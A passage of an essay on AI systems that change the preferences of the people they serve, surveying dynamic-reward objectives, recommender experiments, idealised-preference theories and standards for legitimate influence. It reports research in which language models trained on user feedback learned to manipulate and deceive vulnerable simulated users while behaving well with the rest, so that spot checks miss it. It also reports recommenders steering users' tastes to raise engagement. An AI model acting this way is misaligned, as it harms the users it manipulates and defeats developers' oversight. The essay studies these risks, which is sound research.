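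One theorem about real-time reward covers problems with finitely many states and actions, no chance events and two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function, and only a particular action in a particular state can change it to the other. The change is permanent. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the machine plans for enough steps, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change.

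The proof works because the loss from the change happens once, while the gain continues. If influencing someone loses L at first and then gains g per step, the gains outweigh the loss after about L/g steps, however large L is. Bob can return to his ordinary outlook, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose that in his ordinary outlook he scored the theories at −100,000 instead of −100. Converting him would then produce a net gain from step 1,113. If each step were a video and he watched 20 a day, reaching that step would take about eight weeks.

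One could try to protect Bob by letting his objection grow with the horizon, so that it always outweighs the later gains. But the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and Bob would have to raise his again. Nothing in the model stops this escalation, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting.

Shorter horizons help in two ways. A system that plans for three steps can't find a form of influence that takes ten, and when influence lowers reward at first, three steps may be too few to make up the loss. But some influence raises reward immediately. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets more reward than honest news at the first step and then leaves the user disillusioned. A system that plans only one step ahead shows the clickbait. One that plans further ahead can take that disillusionment into account, which is part of why YouTube explored longer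 horizons. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender find that addicting its users increases its reward.

The effect of lengthening the horizon can even reverse. In one constructed case, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

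It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose only the next video, but base that choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, if developers repeatedly retrain this recommender on the results of its own choices, it will approach the policy of a system that plans for the whole session.

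### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R_t(θ) is the score that the reward function with parameter θ gives to step t. The person's parameter is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. The machine maximises the expected value of the formula in every row except the last.

| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
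|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R_t(θ_t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Pays for changing people into more generous judges |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_t(θ_H) | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives even more reason to influence people |
| Initial reward | Σ_t R_t(θ_0) | The machine gains nothing by changing the judge | Can lock people in, or push them into lives they come to hate |
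| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ if the machine does nothing) R_t(θ) | People change without the machine, and their later views should count | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still push them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t R_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave θ to develop as it would under inaction | Rules out influence completely | Often permits little except inaction |
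| Myopic reward | R_t(θ_t) for the present step only | A machine that ignores the future can't plan to exploit changed preferences | Some influence pays at once, and the machine is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t R_t(θ*) | One reward function, θ*, is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | For every θ, the expected Σ_t R_t(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction | Nobody the person could become should have grounds to wish the machine away | Often permits only inaction |

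The examples of Bob and Derek make the differences clearer. In this comparison, Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, the horizon is at least three steps, and "push" means converting Bob or motivating Derek to become a poet.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Push | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Push | Push until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leave alone | Push |
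| Natural shifts reward | Leave alone | Push |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone | Push |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the machine should leave both men alone. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD guarantee this, because they permit no other action.

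Several of these objectives resemble how developers already train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare finished answers from a language model, so they judge each answer after reading anything in it that might win them over. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, which would help explain why such models flatter people. If a whole answer counts as a single step, though, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons depend on large simplifications.

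The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, is named for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. The machine first discards any policy that scores worse than inaction by even one reward function the person could come to have. From the rest, it picks a policy that no other remaining policy can beat by one of these reward functions without doing worse by another. The machine may influence the person if everyone they might become would accept the influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying stuck is the worst outcome by all three of Taylor's possible reward functions, so the assistant may encourage either career.

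Mara's case is similar, but the result depends on how bad the wrong project would be. Suppose that, judged by either taste she might develop, a winter without the assistant's help is worth 3, the right project 10 and the wrong one 0. Booking the art class fails the test because it is worth 0 judged by the taste for politics, less than the 3 for no help. Booking the meeting with the councillor fails in the same way, so the assistant has to do nothing. If the wrong project is worth 4 instead, both bookings pass and the rule permits either.

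Under this rule, any reward function that the person could come to have can rule out an action, including one she could acquire only through this machine's persuasion. If the assistant could turn Mara into someone who hates all company, the rule could forbid a painting class that she would enjoy under every other reward function she might come to have. The rule would therefore allow a more persuasive machine to do less, even if the machine would never use that ability. An engineer could exclude outlandish reward functions, but would then have to decide which of the person's possible future values count.

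### The same numbers, a different story

Other objectives are possible, and the failure of these eight on a few invented examples doesn't prove that the others would fail too. But Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument. It uses the second example with Bob's numbers, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energises her, and then she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

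Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but be happy for it to nudge Diana. If they are right, no possible objective that uses only the model's numbers can give the right answer for both, because the two problems are mathematically identical.

It is less clear that Diana's trainer should nudge her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this could be paternalistic, and that she may be entitled to spend her evening on the couch. A critic could also say that the examples look identical only because the model leaves out their differences. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, for instance, and Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted someone to nag her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could put everything relevant into the numbers.

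They also acknowledge an important omission. Their reward functions score the machine's actions and the states of the world, but cannot separately score a change from one reward function to another. Bob might not mind the videos much but still be appalled at the thought of becoming someone who enjoys them. The model can represent this only indirectly, by giving a low score to the action that would change him.

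### Putting the preferences into the state

An obvious objection is that none of this needs a new kind of model. If the state of the world included whether Bob is a conspiracy theorist, a single fixed reward function could give different scores to states where he is one and states where he isn't. Armstrong made a related point with his two descriptions of hunger.

Carroll and colleagues agree that this is mathematically possible. They also prove the stronger result that once someone has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function. The new state records everything that has happened so far, and the machine gets no reward until the end, when it receives the total that the chosen objective assigns to the whole history. The same policies are optimal in both versions.

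But one has to choose the objective before doing this. With Bob's outlook in the state, there are at least two fixed reward functions one could write down:

| State and action | Scored by Bob's outlook at the time | Scored by his ordinary outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob, do nothing | +10 | +10 |
| Ordinary Bob, show theories | −100 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist, do nothing | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist, show theories | +100 | −100 |

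Each column is a single, unchanging reward function on the same enlarged set of states. A machine that plans for three steps or more should convert Bob according to the middle column, but leave him alone according to the right-hand column. Enlarging the state doesn't help to choose between the columns. Carroll and colleagues warn that it can even hide the choice, because many people would fill in the middle column without noticing that they had adopted real-time reward.

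A more ambitious version of the objection is that Bob has one true reward function over whole histories, and that the changing ones are distorted views of it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, and they see only two ways to learn it if it does. The machine would need an accurate account of how all Bob's answers depart from that function, or Bob would have to be in a state of mind in which his answers were unbiased. They don't expect either to be possible.

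### Full knowledge doesn't settle it

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the machine knows every reward function the person could have and how each of its actions would change the person's reward function, which is unrealistic. To learn this, they suggest studying a large and varied group of people, on the assumption that people in the same cognitive state have the same reward function and would change in the same way. Mara's assistant would have to assume that she will respond to an art class as other newly retired people like her have.

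The assumption makes their argument stronger, because the machine knows everything about Bob's preferences and still can't tell whether to convert him. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a worst-case result about a different problem, in which the assistant would do better if it could see the human's preferences. Russell is an author of both papers, which together suggest that his proposal needs a method for learning what people want and a decision about whose wants count when learning or helping changes them.

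The machine could treat this decision as another uncertainty, with a credence for each of the eight objectives. It would then need evidence about which is right, most obviously from Bob. But he will probably favour his present outlook if it asks him now, and his new one if it converts him first. The machine could choose the answer by choosing when to ask, so its learning would be riggable unless someone had already decided which version of Bob it should ask.

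### Later work on the model

Carroll later tested a related danger with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and Carroll trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

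The experiment supports the claim that training on approval can reward influence. Because the users were simulated, it can't show how often real people would respond this way, or whether their preferences would stay changed. Real users may not notice manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that people rated manipulative agents about as favourably as a neutral one.

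Kanwal and Tran extend the dynamic-reward model with ideas from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within bounds. They describe preferences as several layers that keep developing, with AI as one of the influences that intermittently reshape them, and they limit how far a system may shift those preferences. Such limits could prevent the most drastic changes while still letting the machine act. But a limit based only on the size of the shift would still treat Bob and Diana the same way, and someone would have to choose how much change is too much.

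*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds a distinction that the dynamic-reward model lacks. When people answer the same moral question differently at different times, some of the changes are legitimate, for example when someone has thought the question through, and an AI system should follow them. Others are random variation that it should ignore. The paper suggests weighting answers differently when the changes are legitimate, and using noise-tolerant training methods when they are random. An engineer can choose between these methods only after working out why the person's answers changed.

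*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges an assumption that the dynamic-reward model shares with assistance games. It denies both that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible. If the paper is right, a list of every reward function Mara could have would still leave out some of what she values. Carroll and colleagues had partly allowed for this in the earlier paper, saying that their reward functions could encode instructions, interests or values instead of preferences. They add that reward functions may not be the best way to represent social norms, although reward functions that can depend on the whole history can produce any behaviour one wants.

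## Aiming at what people would have wanted

A machine that can change people's preferences could still have a fixed objective if it served preferences it can't influence. These could be what people would have wanted if nobody had switched the machine on, or what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Either might give the machine a definite fact to be uncertain about, although nobody would observe it directly.

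### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the first idea with an envelope. Suppose a machine is instructed to maximise whatever reward function someone put in the envelope an hour ago. Its learning is uninfluenceable, because it can't change the past. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write its own reward function and put it in. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, the learning is uninfluenceable again. The machine can still write a message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

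The same trick works on any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π, such as doing nothing. In each environment μ, the default gives every complete history h some probability, and ρ gives probabilities to the reward functions after each history. Combining these gives

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The machine's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. Those actions can give the machine evidence about which environment it is in, but they can't change what the default would have led to in that environment.

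If the child's mother would say banker and its father would say doctor, the child's objective depends on which parent it would ask by default. If the default is to ask the mother, as it was for the comparison agent in the gridworld, the objective is banking, whichever parent the child actually asks. If the default is to ask the father, the objective is medicine. This prevents the child from choosing its career by choosing whom to ask, but it leaves that choice to the designer, who picks the default.

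Under this construction, the machine aims at what people would have wanted under the default, and what they actually say counts only as evidence about that. If someone changes her mind after a good conversation with the machine, the machine has to disregard the change unless she would have changed her mind anyway.

### Comparing a recommender with a random feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied a similar idea to the software that chooses what people see online. Ideally, they would have compared a recommender's effect on users' tastes with how those tastes would develop if users could see and take in everything available. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers used a feed of randomly chosen items instead and called the resulting changes in taste natural preference shifts.

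Each item a simulated user picked received three scores: one based on her preferences at the time, one on her starting preferences, and one on the preferences she would have had by then with the random feed. One recommender learned to maximise the sum of the three scores, and others learned to maximise only the first, which represents engagement.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
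|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only, long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| All three scores, long-term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term engagement recommender drove users towards one region of taste, where they chose more predictably. It did best when judged by the preferences it had given them, and slightly worse than nothing when judged by the other two standards. Adding those two standards to its objective largely prevented this, and engagement fell by about 30%.

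A real company couldn't look up its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. When they trained recommenders entirely on this network's predictions, the one trained on all three scores had a true total of 15.52 and the one trained on engagement alone had 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly but estimated the second total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The researchers had also designed the simulation to reward changing people's preferences, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

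This repair takes as fixed the user's starting preferences and the path they would have taken with the random feed. It gives up some engagement and penalises changes she might welcome. It is also only partial, because a third of the score still comes from her current preferences, which the recommender can change. The random feed also moved the simulated users, away from the region where the engagement recommenders were pushing them, so it is not the same as no feed. If half the videos on a site were about conspiracies, half of a random feed would be too.

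### No credit for changing the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) leave the machine free to affect people but do not reward it for gains that come through changing them. They divide the world into ordinary parts and delicate parts. A delicate part, such as someone's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. To evaluate an action, the machine calculates the reward as if the delicate parts developed as they would after some default action, while everything else responded to the action being evaluated.

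In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent does this to get the 10. A path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

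The machine has no reason to change the delicate part, but it may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no way to prove it. They also point out that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to be what would radicalise him.

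The machine therefore treats the delicate part as fixed in its calculation, though that part can still change in reality. As a result, the machine does not pursue any benefit that would come through such a change, including benefits people want. A tutor built this way would give no weight to the chance that a good lesson makes the pupil curious.

### Mara without the assistant

Suppose that in spring Mara will write down the name of a project and put it in an envelope, and her assistant's objective is whatever she would have written if nobody had switched the assistant on. This works well if she would have taken up painting anyway. The assistant can look at what similar people without assistants end up doing, and it gains nothing by steering her.

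But without help Mara might have spent the winter watching television and left the envelope empty. The formula needs a reward function for that history too, so the designer has to decide what an empty envelope means. If it counts half for each project, as not asking did for the two careers in the gridworld, her assistant values painting and politics at 5 each. Suppose she then goes to a class, loves painting by February and asks the assistant for brushes. If buying paint costs 1, the assistant values painting at 4 and politics at 5, so it books council meetings instead.

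A path-specific assistant can avoid this by starting each calculation from the tastes Mara has at that moment. Suppose that either outing is worth 2 to her for the companionship, and that a project she has come to love is worth another 8. The class has a 0.9 chance of making her love painting, and meeting the councillor has a 0.6 chance of making her love politics. An ordinary assistant values the class at 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 and the meeting at 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, so it books the class because the class is more likely to give her a new love. A path-specific assistant calculates as if she will stay indifferent, so it values both at 2 and might choose the one with the better bus service. If she then falls in love with painting, it helps her paint. It hasn't manipulated her, but what she came to love still depended on the bus service.

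It is also unclear which world counts as the one without the machine. It could be one where Mara's assistant failed to start this morning, one where she never bought an assistant, or one where nobody did. Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for ten years might have been almost a different person without it. In their later paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice and recommend more caution where it is hardest to define.

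Even a well-defined baseline has no special authority. In the world without the assistant, advertisements, loneliness and a persuasive neighbour would still have influenced Mara. Using that world as the standard is useful because it stops the machine from benefiting from its own influence, but the preferences she would have had there aren't necessarily better.

### What a better-informed Mara would want

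Philosophers have long used a different hypothetical, called idealisation, in which the person knows more than she does now. Idealisation defines someone's values as what they would want under better conditions. Unlike Street, who asks what already follows from Mara's practical standpoint, an idealiser asks what Mara would want after the extra information had changed her.

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) applies the idea to morality. Roughly, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise like a normal person. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) applies a similar test to an individual's desires. A desire is rational if it would survive what Brandt calls cognitive psychotherapy, in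 which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind.

But what a fully informed person wants for herself may not suit someone who lacks that information. If Mara already knew what painting was like, she would have no use for a taster session, but the real Mara might need one. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. On his view, what is good for Mara is what a fully informed and rational Mara would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), defines values as what we would be disposed to desire to desire if we imagined them as fully as possible. He allows that values, defined this way, might differ between groups of people.

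These theories fit Mara's case better than the empty envelope does. She has no preference partly because she has never painted or sat on a committee, and an adviser who knew what both were like might have a clear view. Her assistant also can't change the answer, as long as it applies the idealisation to Mara as she was on a fixed date.

### Extrapolating a whole species

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), for a superintelligent machine acting for all of humanity. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act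 where the results agree.

Yudkowsky expected the results to be untidy and named three ways they could be. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when a person would reject the banana if he got it but complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today.

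His advice for decisions humanity has not yet made is relevant to unformed values. The machine should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

He also wanted the machine to require more agreement before steering people towards something than before protecting them from something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. Later in the essay, he reclassified these rules about agreement as something humanity might choose for itself after the first extrapolation.

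### The same experiences in two orders

Full information is hard to define. David Velleman points out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that different representations of the same fact can move a person differently. A film of Mara's future committee meetings might put her off politics, while an accurate summary of what the meetings achieved might attract her. The instruction to make the facts vivid doesn't determine whether to show her the film or the summary.

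David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a problem about comparing lives. To know what a life is like, the adviser may have to live it, but knowing about other lives can make this impossible. In one of his examples, an adviser who has already tried society's other options can't experience the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what those options are. One could wipe the adviser's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that this would produce a perspective we should trust. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that anyone able to appreciate so many different lives might have a very different personality from the person she advises. Mara could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should determine what is good for her.

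In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that reflection may also end in different places depending on where it starts and what comes first. An example shows how this could happen even if Mara ends up with the same information.

We can represent her leaning as a number that starts at 0, where positive numbers favour painting and negative numbers favour politics. A month with a good painting teacher adds 4, and a month on a successful campaign to save the library subtracts 4. But an experience that goes against her current leaning has only half its usual effect, because she sees it partly as someone who already prefers the alternative. For example, after a month of painting, she notices how drab the committee room is.

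| Order | After the first month | After the second month | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting, then the campaign | +4 | +4 − 2 = +2 | Painting |
| The campaign, then painting | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 | Politics |

Longer reflection makes the difference larger. If Mara repeats both months in the same order, she reaches +4 in one case and −4 in the other, and each further repetition moves her another 2 points in the same direction. The example assumes this psychology and doesn't show that people have it. If both experiences always had their full effect, either order would bring her back to 0, and she would have no preference to report. But when Ariely and colleagues paid students to listen to unpleasant noise, the students behaved somewhat like Mara, since groups that had started from different anchors did not converge.

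Carlsmith gives a harder case, in which the disagreement is about whether to have an experience at all. A novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. Full information seems to require that he read it. He might call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. No independent truth about value can settle this, because on this theory his idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for him.

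### What to do with several end points

A defender can hope that most routes lead to the same preferences. In the example, this would happen if a strong enough experience of either project outweighed everything before it. Whether people are like this is an empirical question, and nobody has observed a fully informed person. Carlsmith replies more modestly that his possible idealised selves may agree on a lot, even if not on everything. It's unlikely that many of them would want to devote their resources to eating bricks. Similarly, if Mara would hate working alone in a windowless office whatever order her experiences came in, the assistant can rule that out without knowing which order is the right one.

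Another reply is to spread probability over the end points. Suppose Mara could have three formative experiences this year, in any of six orders, and would choose painting after four of those orders. The assistant could then give painting a credence of 2/3 and value it at about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for politics. That way, the assistant could keep its usual mathematics and hedge between the two.

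The weights are hard to choose. The assistant could count all six orders equally, or weight each by how likely Mara is to go through it without help, which brings back the world without the machine. The second method might put 70% of the weight on the two orders that lead to politics, because the council elections come early in the year. The assistant could also weight each order by how likely its own bookings make it, but then it could raise its credence in painting by changing the bookings. And if no order is the correct one, the share of orders that lead to painting isn't the probability that painting is the right answer. The assistant could learn from further evidence exactly where each order leads and still have as wide a spread as before.

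Yudkowsky's use of spread is easier to defend, because he treats it mainly as a reason for restraint. In the later post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes superposing humanity's possible reflective equilibria. These are the settled views people could reach by adjusting their principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The machine would act on whatever has the most coherent support among them. This could give Mara's assistant reason to protect her health and keep both projects open, but it might never determine which one to choose.

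### Who chooses the conditions

Some idealisation requires hardly any value judgment. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes only helps him get the diamond he already wanted. Yudkowsky's next example requires more judgment. Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

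Few people would object to that result, but Carlsmith questions the general rule. The wish to harm someone and the wish to be free of that wish are both desires, and he asks why the second should automatically win. The closeted lesbian in Greif's example might wish she weren't attracted to women. A machine that made her more like the person she wishes she were would remove the attraction. If it first gave her more knowledge and a better understanding of herself, she might lose the wish instead. The outcome could depend on which improvement the machine made first.

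Carlsmith considers three ways to justify one procedure over the others, and finds problems with all of them. Designers could look for a procedure that is correct whatever the person thinks, but even complete information doesn't settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. They could use the procedure she favours now, but she may be torn about that too, and this approach would make it impossible for her to be wrong about which procedure is right. Or they could use the procedure her idealised self would favour, but this is circular, because they need a procedure to find that self. Approval from the person a procedure produces isn't enough to justify it, since successful brainwashing could also win that approval.

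Yudkowsky answers that the first procedure only needs to be good enough to ask people which procedure they would want next. This gives humanity a chance to correct the programmers' mistakes. But he accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he concedes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Carroll and colleagues, who class his proposal as a form of privileged reward, add that the selves people aspire to may be unreachable in practice, in which case nobody could check a machine's answer by asking those selves.

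Choosing how to idealise a person is therefore a value judgment, and it becomes a larger one as the idealised person differs more from the real one. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and decide for themselves how far to defer to them. When a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self's values.

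Mara could use her assistant's predictions in the same way. The assistant might tell her that she would choose painting after four of the six orders, and she could take this as advice or ignore it. But the prediction, like any forecast about herself, could affect her choice, and the assistant would have chosen which six orders to describe.

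## Judging how values are formed

If every target depends on who chose it, a designer could set standards for influence instead of looking for a target. The designer would then ask whether the way Mara came to want painting was acceptable, and would apply the same test to anything else she came to want. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable, as a step towards the claim that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't. Legitimacy here depends on how the change came about. Ammann borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Judging the result is harder, because when a person's values change, so does the standard she would judge it by.

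Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. He resembles Callard's aspirants, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case is worse. Ammann thinks the difference is how far the person directs the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, who becomes obsessed after a recommender system supplies a stream of jazz videos, falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

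A commenter objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where standing still is dangerous. Ammann found this somewhat persuasive but preferred to accept that the standard would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. An answer that rules out fewer good changes is that someone can direct a change by choosing it beforehand with a fair idea of what it involves, as Mara would if she signed up for a full year on the council.

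Ammann's workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that permanently held Mara to what she wanted on Monday would fail the second requirement.

### Preferences that fit the options

What people can't have also affects what they want. In Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a fair distribution is one that satisfies people's wants, then the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, and asks why they should decide who gets what.

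A machine could produce adaptive preferences by hiding options. Suppose Mara's assistant never mentions that the council has a vacancy. She believes politics is closed to her, decides it is all petty squabbling, and settles happily into painting. If the assistant were scored on her satisfaction, it would get the highest score.

Adapting to one's limits can also be sensible. A pianist who injures a hand may deliberately cultivate an interest in singing. Elster would call this character planning, and he sees nothing wrong with it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for a principled way to distinguish character planning from adaptation that undermines autonomy. Whether the process is conscious can't be the difference, because hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously without threatening anyone's autonomy. Approval from a higher-order preference (a preference about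 one's own preferences) doesn't work either. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't hate it, because her upbringing taught her to be obedient. Her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offered her little else.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. For example, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience find they want some. If they learn about the adverts, they may see the desire as an unwanted craving, or they may find their own reasons to have ice cream anyway. Either way, they no longer have a sincere preference that the adverts alone explain. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises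 he believes it because they are out of reach.

Developers could test for covert influence by telling half of an assistant's users exactly how it influences them and checking whether those users still want what the others want. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, so passing the test wouldn't prove that an influence was acceptable.

### Asking people afterwards

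A simpler test is to ask people whether they are glad. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. In their view, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains where this test works. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and he is glad that his doctor texts him reminders. Ted wants to quit smoking, and he is glad that graphic warnings on the packets finally made him do it. Mary, however, has no prior preference about health insurance. She prefers whichever plan she gets by default, cheap or expensive, so either default passes the test. Sunstein replies that the test still rules out anything Mary would dislike afterwards. To choose among the remaining options, he would look directly at people's welfare, or at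 what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother, as a reason to be wary of approval that the influence itself has produced.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem with life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they chose. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes someone who wants to remain childless. If the government nudged this person into adopting, the nudge would pass the test, but only because adopting had changed what the person valued.

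An obvious fix is to ask both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this fix can fail too, using numbers for how much someone values each life. In both of his cases, a person who doesn't adopt keeps their earlier values.

| Case | When the person is asked | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before | 120 | 128 |
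| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge passes the test. But adopting gives this person a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have valued at 120.

Pettigrew therefore takes a weighted average over the person's present and future selves. If the present self has a weight of 3/4, adopting is worth 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent. This is less than 120, so the nudge now fails the test. For the happy parent, adopting is worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes.

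The average is vulnerable to a persuasive machine, though. Any weight above 1/30 on the later self is enough for the nudge towards happy parenthood to pass. If the new enthusiasm were worth 1,280 instead of 128, a weight of just over 1/318 would be enough. A machine that could make people fervent enough would almost always pass, except where Pettigrew allows people's present selves to ignore the new values because they are so abhorrent. He also notes that people often haven't settled how much weight to give their future selves, so these weights may not exist yet either.

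Later endorsement is more useful for detecting bad influence than for confirming good influence. If Mara regrets the art class, something has probably gone wrong. If she is delighted with it, the class may have suited her, or the assistant may have been good at changing her.

### Five constraints on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment combines several of these standards in one model. It starts from three axioms: preferences have layers, they change over time, and people construct them through interaction. The layers are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Mara might want to stay in tonight, plan to learn to draw, think of herself as a neighbour people can rely on, and value fairness.

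At each step t, the model contains the state of the world x_t, the person's layered preferences θ_t, her beliefs b_t, the machine's action a_t, and the interaction structure m_t, which is how the machine presents information, frames options and asks questions. They change together according to

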